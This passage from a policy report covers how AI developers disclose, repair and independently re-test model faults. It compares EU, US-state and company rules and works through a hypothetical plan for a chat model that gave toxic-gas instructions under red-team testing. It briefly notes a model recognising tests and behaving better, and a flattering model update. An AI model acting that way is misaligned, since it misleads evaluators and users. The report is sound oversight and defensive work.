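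Both states exempt these reports from freedom-of-information requests and will publish only anonymous annual totals, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. The public will therefore not be able to follow a single fault from report to repair, the way it can follow a drug study in the FDA's register.

The European Union requires more. Its AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of these models to report "without undue delay" on serious incidents and "possible corrective measures". A serious incident is again an event that has already happened, such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

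The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". The developer reports an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and sends updates every four weeks until it is resolved. A final report follows within 60 days of the resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must include a root-cause analysis and the corrective actions. This is a better follow-up system than either state has, but it sets no deadline for resolving the incident.

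### The duty to repair

The EU also comes closest to requiring a repair. Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", even if no incident has occurred. If the toxic-gas finding concerned one of the most capable models, the developer would probably have to act on it even though nobody was hurt, but the Act sets no deadline for doing so.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that sign it to keep assessing and reducing risks after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), the Code also requires them to base "go/no-go decisions" on whether they judge the risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, then reassess the risks before going ahead.

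That new assessment is the closest thing to a compulsory re-test in any of these texts. Signatories must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, according to the passage quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. They are exempt in some cases, for instance if they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Each developer decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, but must explain its reasoning in a report to the EU's AI Office.

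Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* allows the Commission to request mitigation. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

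Under the Act, a provider can offer commitments while it is discussing a concern with the AI Office. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action, even before the provider has carried out the repair. To give the same assurance as an FDA close-out letter, the Commission would need to include a re-test in the commitments.

California and New York regulate less directly. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, including how they reduce catastrophic risks and respond to critical incidents. Developers decide what to promise in the framework, and the state attorney general can sue if they break a promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. By comparison, the largest EU fine for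 a company with $10 billion in revenue would be about $300 million.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours light regulation, defends the states' approach, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The approach also avoids writing a bad test into law. However, it gives developers a reason to promise less. A company can break the law by missing its own 30-day deadline for repairing every serious fault, but probably not if it promised only to "respond appropriately". Developers can also weaken their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

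### The duty to prove the repair

No state requires a developer to show evidence that a fix works, but the three states that have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk all prohibit developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about that risk from their models or how they manage it. A company could therefore break the law by announcing that it had fixed a weapons-related weakness when it knew the attack still worked. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so a developer that never re-tested might avoid liability by arguing that it believed its engineers. The rule still gives careful companies a good reason to keep their test results.

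Some repairs also require new disclosures. If a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, it must publish a new transparency report, which for large developers includes risk assessments and the extent of outside testing. Each developer defines what counts as substantial in its own framework. Heavy retraining might qualify, but a new filter or system prompt probably would not, even if it were the whole repair.

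In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The annual audits start in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material failure to comply, with recommendations. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

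An Illinois auditor will check whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. This check may not involve testing a model. If the developer committed in its framework to re-test after each serious finding, the auditor can ask for the results. If the framework contains no such commitment, the auditor can only recommend adding one, and the audit provisions do not require the developer to accept recommendations.

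The most direct rule on checking a repair is in ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. An organisation that fails to meet a requirement must deal with the failure, consider whether to remove its cause, and review whether the corrective action was effective. Auditors who certify the organisation can ask for records of these steps. But the standard concerns the management system, so a certificate does not show that a particular model resists a particular attack.

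### What the companies promise

State law can make a company's framework enforceable, so the framework's wording matters. The versions in force in late 2025, which the Future of Life Institute listed, deal mainly with dangerous abilities and whether safeguards are strong enough. They deal only indirectly with an outsider's report of a fault.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 made the firmest promise. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could put in place at once, the company would promptly take interim measures to reduce the risk. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. The version Anthropic issued in February 2026 relies less on such fixed requirements and more on published plans and regular risk reports, which METR has been reviewing.

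Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company's leaders decide how to respond to a finding, on the advice of an internal safety group that can ask for stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI would seek outside testing of safeguards if it thought a release warranted it and good testers were available. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection. After the Hugging Face incident, the company promised to rewrite its safety rules.

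Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a *safety case* before the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body reviews it, and the company updates it and the safeguards after release as needed. This requirement suits remediation best because a new finding can contradict a specific part of the argument. But an outsider who reports such a finding has no right to see the revised safety case.

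None of the three gives a number of days for a repair. The table compares them with the laws.

| Text | Report an incident | Repair the fault | Prove the repair | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | "Mitigate" systemic risks, no deadline | No explicit duty | Commission may evaluate the model |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | 2 to 15 days, then every four weeks | Make the risk acceptable before going ahead | New risk assessment | External evaluators, with exceptions |
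| California SB 53, in force | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Follow own framework | No duty, but false claims are illegal | Attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Follow own framework | No duty, but false claims are illegal | Attorney general can sue |
| Illinois act, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Follow own framework, from 2028 | No duty, but false claims are illegal | Yearly audit, from 2028 |
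| Company frameworks, 2025 versions | No general deadline | Stronger safeguards, limited release or withdrawal | Internal review | Largely the company's choice |

### Ninety days to fix a software flaw

Software security has relied more on custom than on law. In *coordinated disclosure*, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers and agrees to keep it secret while they repair it. Many researchers also set a deadline, most commonly 90 days, after which they publish the flaw whether or not a repair exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularized the 90-day deadline starting in 2014. Researchers often publish sooner if criminals are already using the flaw, and some allow extra time after a repair for users to install it.

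The deadline gives the company a reason to act even if it has no legal duty to. It also lets users protect themselves by installing an update, switching off a feature or changing products.

AI developers now find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) states that the company does "not commit to strict publication timelines" for these flaws. OpenAI normally waits for the maintainer's consent, but may publish without it if the maintainer has not acted "with appropriate diligence". An outside evaluator could reasonably want the same right when reporting a fault in one of OpenAI's models.

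Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found in other organisations' software. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the list in November 2026 and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4 percent of these flaws were therefore marked as fixed.

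The ledger is useful because it let VulnCheck calculate this figure. Nobody can do the same for faults that testers have reported in AI models. But 4 percent is a poor measure of how well maintainers respond, because many of the reports may be recent and some maintainers may have repaired a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. An entry marked "fixed" also doesn't show that anyone attacked the repaired software to test the fix.

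The backlog suggests that AI can find flaws much faster than people can repair them. Suppose an AI system sends 150 valid reports on one day to a volunteer who can repair ten a month. After 90 days she has repaired 30, and under a strict 90-day deadline the other 120 would become public without a fix. She would need more staff, AI tools that write good repairs, or a way to deal with the most dangerous flaws first.

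#### Why a model is harder

A 90-day deadline suits faults in AI models less well than software flaws. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by removing a specific mistake, but a model may still be vulnerable to variants of a reported jailbreak after its developer blocks the original by day 90. AISI's work with OpenAI on biological safeguards took about four months.

Publication can also harm people who had no part in the delay. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, including open-weight ones. Users of a hosted chat model can do little with the information because they can't repair the model, though a business that builds on it could add a filter or switch supplier.

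A hosted model should need less time than ordinary software in one respect, because customers have nothing to install. A deadline for an interim measure could therefore be much shorter than 90 days.

### Three proposals for outside checks

Longpre and more than 30 co-authors argued in 2025 for bringing much of this system to AI. They want testers to report flaws on a standard form, and developers to promise not to punish or sue people who test in good faith, a protection known as a *safe harbor*. A central hub would pass each report to every company whose product might share the flaw. Two of the co-authors, Cohen and Sherrets, make the case in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. They favour a "default to disclosure" and note that broad bans on reverse engineering in companies' terms of service can deter researchers. Their employer, HackerOne,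 runs paid flaw-reporting programs, so it would gain business from the idea.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to have secure access to models, training records and staff, and to publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. It argues that public disclosure alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are "legitimately confidential" and need an expert to interpret them. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, where the Hugging Face incident began.

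Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. The paper's most useful idea for remediation is that auditors should state the conditions under which a finding remains valid, and that the finding should lapse when those conditions change. An auditor's approval of version 3.1 of a model would then end when the developer released a substantially different version.

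The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include the leading American developers, would leave the main assessment with the developer. Outsiders could repeat important tests or review the developer's methods to confirm its work, attack the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum says these outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. It acknowledges that documents under review describe intended designs, which may differ from how the product operates, and that repeating a test exactly requires a nearly identical version of the model.

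### Where the proposals conflict

All three proposals favour outside testing, and a developer could adopt parts of each. They conflict over secrecy, money and time.

#### How much to publish

Cohen and Sherrets want other companies and researchers to learn about a flaw, since it may affect them too. Auditors can't easily tell them if their contracts require secrecy. Brundage and colleagues can reply that someone who tests only the public product will never see the company's logs, its internal models or the results it chose not to report. Even if a public report showed that an attack worked, only someone with access to the company's systems could confirm that the repair reached all of them.

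The Forum would give even the assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Its best argument is security, because each additional person with access to a model's weights or a working attack gives criminals another person to steal them from. But the developer decides what is necessary, and it may not know which record would expose its mistake. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth hacking incident only while gathering material for METR.

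A public register could list facts that give attackers little help, such as the date of a fix and the re-test result, while an auditor checks the rest in private. Developers might still object that a public list of unrepaired faults shows attackers where to look, so an entry may have to stay vague until an interim measure is in place.

#### Who pays and who chooses

Under the Forum's approach, developers bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A developer could therefore pick a friendly tester, or not invite back one that had found too many problems. In the Forum's defence, few organisations can do this testing, and a government that assigned testers might choose people who did not understand the system. The Forum lists "sustainable funding models" among the problems still to solve.

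Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and from linking payment to the audit's results. An auditor that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

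New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its oversight office, so they will pay for supervision without choosing who does it. The state could fund re-tests the same way, but it would need the power to order them and far more staff than it has now.

Independent researchers can report flaws without being invited, which avoids the problem of selection. But they work for free or for rewards that the developer usually funds, and they may prefer faults that are quick to find. A developer could not count on them to check a repair.

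#### Whether deadlines make repairs worse

A developer that knows a finding will be published on day 90 has a strong incentive to block only the reported attack and announce a fix. The experiments on repaired models show how easily such an announcement could mislead people. Developers can also argue that rushed retraining may introduce new faults, as OpenAI's flattery update did even without a deadline.

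Supporters of deadlines reasonably blame shallow repairs on weak tests. If the developer has to pass a re-test with new variants of the attack, blocking only the original wording will not be enough, however tight the deadline. Without a deadline, a company may not fix the problem at all.

There is little direct evidence for either side, because so few AI faults have had a public deadline. But the two sides are partly arguing about different deadlines. A fixed date for an interim measure or a progress report leaves time for a thorough repair, and the EU Code's four-weekly updates on serious incidents already work this way. A fixed date for publishing a working attack is much harder to justify if the attack also works on other companies' models. The hardest case is a developer that reports on time every month but never finishes the repair. Somebody outside the company then needs the power to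 restrict the model. Only the European Commission clearly has that power among the authorities described here.

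## A worked remediation plan for one model deficiency

The plan below is an original proposal for how a developer should repair an AI model, from first report to closure, so that somebody else can check the result. No law or standard sets out such a process, and no regulator prescribes the plan's deadlines. The companies, dates and results in it are invented.

The plan deals with a larger version of the toxic-gas case. In February 2027, a testing company runs 500 trials on version 3.1 of a hosted chat model, using 50 scenarios with ten wordings each. In 60 of the trials, or 12 percent, the model gives usable instructions for making the gas. The company sends its report to the developer on Monday 1 March. People can reach the model through the developer's app, its API and another firm's cloud service.

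### The entries

Much of the template comes from a form that cloud companies fill in for FedRAMP (2021), the US government's programme for approving cloud services. For each known weakness, the provider must list a unique number, who found it, a responsible person and a completion date. The provider may not change the detection date or the original deadline, and must record any delay in a separate column. The form therefore still shows when a repair is late, whereas the FDA's register does not do this for late drug studies.

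| Entry | Content | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 2027-014: the model gives usable instructions for making a toxic gas | The number lets three companies match their records. The description covers the behaviour, so the finding stays open if the same answer comes out by another route. |
| Version and settings | Version 3.1 and the hash of its package, default system prompt and filters, no tools, sampling temperature 1.0, tests from 15 to 19 February | Each of these can change the failure rate. (Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words.) |
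| Severity | High: help with serious violence, no known use | Severity determines the deadlines. |
| Interim measure | A broad filter on questions about making toxic gases | A filter is quick to install. It also blocks some harmless questions, which gives the developer a reason to finish the repair. |
| Cause | Provisional: refusal training included few requests disguised as fiction | Engineers need a theory to work from, but it may be wrong, so the re-test does not rely on it. |
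| Planned fix | More training on disguised requests, plus a narrower filter | The training addresses the suspected cause, and the narrower filter blocks fewer harmless questions than the interim one. |
| Affected deployments | App, API and cloud service, with separate dates for each | Attackers can move to whichever route is still unrepaired. |
| Milestones | Interim measure 4 March, acceptance criterion 8 March, cause and log search 15 March, fix ready 31 March, re-test result 15 April, fix on all routes 30 April, closure decision 4 June | The criterion comes before the fix, so neither side can adjust it to the result. |
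| Re-testers | The company that found the fault, and a second company for adaptive testing | The first knows the fault best. The second has no earlier finding to defend. |
| Acceptance criterion | No usable answers in 300 new scenarios, plus the other results listed under the re-test | A number leaves less room for argument than "substantially improved". |
| Missed date | If the interim measure is late, the developer takes the model off the unprotected route that day. If a later date slips, the filter stays and no successor model goes on sale until it passes the re-test. | The consequence takes effect without a new negotiation. |
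| Closure | The first testing company declares it and the second countersigns | The developer cannot close a finding about its own product. |

Deadlines run from when the developer receives the report, even if its staff take a week to read it. FINOS's *Vulnerability Remediation SLAs*, guidance from an open-source group for the financial industry, recommends counting from the first report so that slow sorting of reports doesn't extend every deadline. It also suggests time-limited waivers that escalate automatically. In this plan, the developer can ask once for up to 14 extra days, giving its reasons before the deadline passes. The first testing company decides whether to grant the extension, and the original date stays on the record.

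On 5 March, that company checks the interim filter by resending the 60 successful requests on each route. The filter then stays in place until the repaired model passes the re-test. Chemistry teachers will probably complain, and unless that condition is in writing, the developer might give in to them, as British police chiefs did when they reversed a change to their face recognition threshold.

In the log search due on 15 March, the developer checks requests from before the finding for anyone who had already used the same kind of attack successfully. If it finds anyone, the severity rises to critical.

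### Faster and slower timetables

| Severity | Typical finding | Interim measure | Fix ready | Re-test result | Fix on all routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Help with mass-casualty weapons, or an attack that people are already using to cause serious harm | 24 hours | 14 days | 21 days | 30 days |
| High | Usable help with serious violence, no known use | 3 days | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days |
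| Moderate | Prohibited help that could cause limited harm | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Low | A broken rule with little prospect of injury | 30 days | 120 days | 150 days | 180 days |

US rules for cloud security already vary deadlines this much. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), which becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026 with a grace period until March, sets target times by potential damage, exposure to the internet and ease of attack. In the strictest class, providers should reduce the worst flaws within 12 hours and the mildest within 192 days. A separate directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sets deadlines of 3 to 60 days for federal agencies, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability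 Patching by Risk* reports that the three-day limit applies to exposed flaws that attackers are exploiting, can exploit automatically and can use to take full control.

The proposal allows three days for an interim measure but a month for the fix, because retraining a model and checking it for side effects usually takes longer than installing a software update. FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, now superseded, also allowed 30 days for high and critical risks.

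FedRAMP uses "mitigation" to mean reducing the risk from a flaw and "remediation", more narrowly than usual, to mean removing the flaw entirely. In its notice on the CISA directive, FedRAMP explains that mitigation may be enough once attackers can no longer reach the flaw from the internet or exploit it automatically. Developers can rarely remove a weakness from a model entirely, so the proposal also allows them to reduce it instead. But the interim filter can become the permanent fix only if it passes the whole re-test, including the limit on needless refusals.

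### How many clean trials are enough

The original 12 percent failure rate is an estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The formula is the square root of the failure rate times the success rate divided by the number of trials. Here that is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500), or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 9.2 to 14.8 percent.

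That interval is too narrow if ten wordings of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error up to three times as large in the benchmarks Miller checked.

After the repair, the testers hope to see no failures at all. If the model still fails at a rate *p*, it gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which a completely clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the formula for small medical trials, which often see no side effects:

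upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 trials, the limit is 0.99 percent. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives 1 percent. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a clinical trial.

A model can have a clean run and still have a failure rate above zero. A model that fails 0.5 percent of the time has a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If someone then makes 200 attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63 percent. The public record should therefore give the upper limit on the failure rate and avoid the word "fixed".

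#### Ten wordings are not ten scenarios

Writing 300 scenarios takes time, so a tester might write 30 and reword each one ten times. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction to such tests, the *design effect*. It equals 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of wordings per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. A correlation of 0 means each wording provides completely new information, and 1 means all ten wordings of a scenario always give the same result.

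With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 trials therefore carry about as much information as 300 / 5.5, or 55, independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5.5 percent by the rule of three. Kaur warns that using the reduced number of trials in this rule is only a first approximation. A fuller beta-binomial model, which lets each scenario have its own failure rate, gives an upper limit of about 3.4 percent. Under either method, the developer could not claim a failure rate below 1 percent.

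A run without failures does not show whether failures would have come in groups, so the testers have to estimate the correlation from the failures of version 3.1. The proposal mostly avoids the problem by requiring 300 different scenarios with one attempt each.

#### The risk of rejecting a good repair

A zero-failure criterion can reject an adequately repaired model. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. A test of 628 scenarios that allows up to two failures provides the same assurance that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but this model would fail that test only about 3 percent of the time. The developer may choose the longer test at its own expense if it decides by 8 March, because switching after seeing a failure would make a pass more likely than calculated here.

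### The re-test

| Part | What the testers do | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original cases | Send each of the 60 successful requests five more times | No usable answers |
| Held-out variants | Send 300 new scenarios once each to version 3.1 and to the repaired version | No usable answers from the repaired version |
| Adaptive testing | Ten testers who know the fix each attack the repaired version for a day; five others attack version 3.1 | No successes against the repaired version, at least four against version 3.1 |
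| Side effects | Send 1,000 harmless chemistry questions to both versions | Refusals rise by no more than 2 percentage points |
| Ordinary use | After release, send 100 of the 300 scenarios on each route from ordinary accounts, and review a sample of real traffic | No usable answers |
| Successor models | Send 300 fresh scenarios to each new version for two years | No usable answers |

Chemists grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. The held-out scenarios provide the main result, since the developer has seen the original cases. Version 3.1 also answers the held-out scenarios, as a baseline. Miller explains that using the same scenarios for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because neither version gets an easier set.

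Testing each scenario once estimates an average efficiently, but it can misjudge an individual scenario. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single attempts on a small Llama model disagreed with the majority result from 20 attempts for about 7.5 percent of requests. Using three attempts reduced the disagreement to 5 percent. If the testers have time left, they should repeat the scenarios that most resemble the original failures.

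In the adaptive test, Kaur counts each campaign, rather than each request, as one trial, because an attacker who learns from each of 100 requests has not made 100 independent attempts. Ten failed campaigns therefore put an upper limit of 26 percent on the chance that a similar campaign would succeed.

But a campaign can provide much more evidence than a single request. Suppose a day's attack would break a faulty model 90 percent of the time and a well-repaired one 10 percent of the time. If the attack fails, the odds that the repair is good rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a fault occurs once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000.

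The attacks on version 3.1 check the testers' skill, but they do not show how often the same testers would break a well-repaired model. If that rate were 85 percent instead of 10, five failed campaigns together would provide less evidence than the single one above.

Ordinary use needs a separate check, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave better, and partly because tests tend to be worded unusually. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from everyday use, so the comparison does not show whether the tests resemble real attacks.

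A model can also seem safe in a small trial but reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, then use the highest estimates to forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many requests. The testers could use this method to decide how much real traffic to review.

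### The public entry and the confidential annex

The public entry appears by 8 March, by which time the interim filter should be running on every route. After a successful repair, it might read:

> Finding 2027-014 (high severity) was that version 3.1 gave prohibited chemical help in 60 of 500 trials. It was reported on 1 March, and an interim filter was in place on all routes on 4 March. The re-test was due on 15 April and completed on 14 April, with 0 failures in 300 new scenarios (95% upper limit 1%). Refusals of harmless questions rose by 1.2 points. The fix was in place on all routes on 30 April, and the finding was closed for version 3.1.1 on 4 June.

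It also names both testing companies and links to any earlier failed re-tests. If a route is still unprotected on 8 March, the entry leaves out the subject and the route until the developer has dealt with it.

The annex contains the attack wordings, the scenarios, the model's answers, the filter rules, the training examples and the results of the log search. The developer and the two testing companies can read it, and a regulator can on request. The cloud firm gets only what it needs to install the fix.

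FedRAMP's template handles the same problem by having providers italicize sensitive passages, but a separate annex is harder to publish by accident. Similarly, AISI recommends that outside experts review a developer's full argument that its safeguards are sufficient, while the public may get a redacted version.

On 8 March, the first testing company also publishes a hash of the file containing the 300 scenarios. The hash reveals nothing about their content, but anyone who later gains access to the annex can recompute it and confirm that nobody replaced the difficult scenarios with easier ones.

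### A pass and a partial failure

In the first outcome, the repaired version 3.1.1 gives no usable answers to the original requests or the 300 new scenarios, while version 3.1 fails 30 of the same 300. No adaptive attack succeeds against the repaired version, while four of the five succeed against version 3.1. The repaired version refuses 33 in 1,000 harmless questions, up from 21. The developer replaces the broad filter with the narrow one on all three routes by 30 April, and the tests from ordinary accounts in May find nothing. The two testing companies record closure on 4 June.

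The finding is closed only for version 3.1.1. If the developer releases version 3.2 in July, the finding reopens and stays open until the new version passes the evaluation on fresh scenarios.

In the second outcome, the model passes the test on the original requests but gives usable answers to four of the 300 new scenarios, all in languages other than English. Its failure rate has fallen from 10 to 1.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.4 to 3.4 percent. The model has not met the criterion, although the developer could truthfully announce an 87 percent reduction in the failure rate.

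The developer should still deploy version 3.1.1, since it is much safer than version 3.1, but the broad filter stays in front of it. The public entry lists the result as "4 of 300, criterion not met", and the developer has 30 days to try again. The developer may look at the four failures to learn from them, but the testers then have to write a completely new set of scenarios.

Repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing one test of 300 scenarios, but about a 14 percent chance of passing at least one of three. The second re-test therefore uses 450 scenarios, which the same model would have about a 1 percent chance of passing, and the record includes every attempt. If the model fails again, the developer must stop it from answering questions about toxic gases on any route until a later version passes. Poison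 control centres and other users who need those answers would have to apply for access.

### Comparison with existing procedures

The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School tests AI tools for medical learners. Under its *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* procedure, an applicant may repair a deficiency and ask for more testing. The lab decides whether a limited or full reassessment is needed, and both sides agree in writing on the scope, schedule and fee before the reassessment begins.

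The proposal borrows two of the lab's rules. Under the first, applicants may correct factual errors in a draft report but do not control its ratings or conclusions. The second lists changes that may require a reassessment, including a new model version, different system instructions and changes to safety controls. The proposal uses this list to decide when a closed finding needs another check.

The lab's procedure is voluntary, however, and has no deadline for repairs. Its standard test has 25 scenarios, which the lab chooses deliberately and does not present as a random sample. Even if they were random, passing all 25 would only put an upper limit of 11 percent on the failure rate, barely below the unrepaired model's 12 percent. The test is adequate for finding obvious weaknesses in a teaching tool but not for verifying a repair like this one.

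The second comparison is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for companies that need to protect AI models from the most capable governments. It requires developers of systems and components to "implement a verifiable flaw remediation process" and correct the flaws that testing finds. Contracts specify the acceptance criteria for that process and the evidence needed to show that the developer has followed it.

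The requirement comes word for word from NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The guidance added in the SL5 draft covers hardware issues, such as detecting counterfeit parts, but not how to verify a change in a model's behaviour. A large customer could fill that gap by attaching a plan like this one to its contract. Elsewhere, the draft calls for organisations to record which version of a detector screened which data, so they can rescan it when detection improves. A developer that kept such records could repeat its log search once it had a better filter.

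The proposal differs from FedRAMP mainly in when an item can be closed. Under FedRAMP's older procedure, a provider could move an item to its closed list once it had applied the corrections and collected evidence. The outside assessor might not confirm this until the next annual assessment. In the proposal, the check comes before closure, as it does with the FDA's close-out letters.

### Objections to the plan

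An outside re-test would cost roughly $60,000 under the following assumptions. If each new scenario takes 20 minutes to write and each answer takes five minutes to grade, writing the scenarios takes 100 hours and grading 900 answers takes 75. Fifteen one-day attacks take another 120 hours, for a total of about 300 hours at $200 an hour. A leading developer can easily afford that, but a small one may not be able to.

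For a moderate finding, the testers could accept an upper limit of 5 percent on the failure rate, which requires only 59 trials without a failure. They can also stop repeating a prompt after about 20 to 50 attempts, since *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settle by then. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes ranking the prompts that have not yet failed by how likely they are to fail, then using the remaining budget to test the highest-ranked ones.

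The objection is much stronger for rare but catastrophic faults. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 0.01 percent takes about 30,000. Kaur concludes that below some failure rate no affordable benchmark can provide the evidence. The developer would then have to rely on other measures, such as removing the dangerous knowledge from the training data or limiting access to people whose identity it has checked.

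The interim filter answers the objection that 60 days is too long to leave a dangerous fault in a product, but only if it works, so the testers check it on the fifth day. The re-test takes up 15 of the 60 days, and customers can use the model throughout, which should reassure developers who worry that re-tests will delay their releases. If the developer replaces version 3.1 before the re-test, the finding transfers to the new version, so the developer can't get rid of it by releasing new versions quickly.

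The hardest objection is that a testing company that depends on developers for early access may understate a serious fault in order to be invited back. Once the finding is on record, the numerical criterion, the published hash, the public counts and the second company's signature make this harder to do. The developer also pays both companies' fees in advance, whatever the result, and may not end either contract before closure.

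These rules do little to prevent leniency before the plan begins. The first company could double the time allowed for the repair by rating the fault moderate instead of high, and if it never reported the fault, there would be no plan. The second company should therefore rate the severity without seeing the first rating. That helps only if the second company does not depend on the same developer, so a regulator or a common industry fund should choose it and pay its fee.
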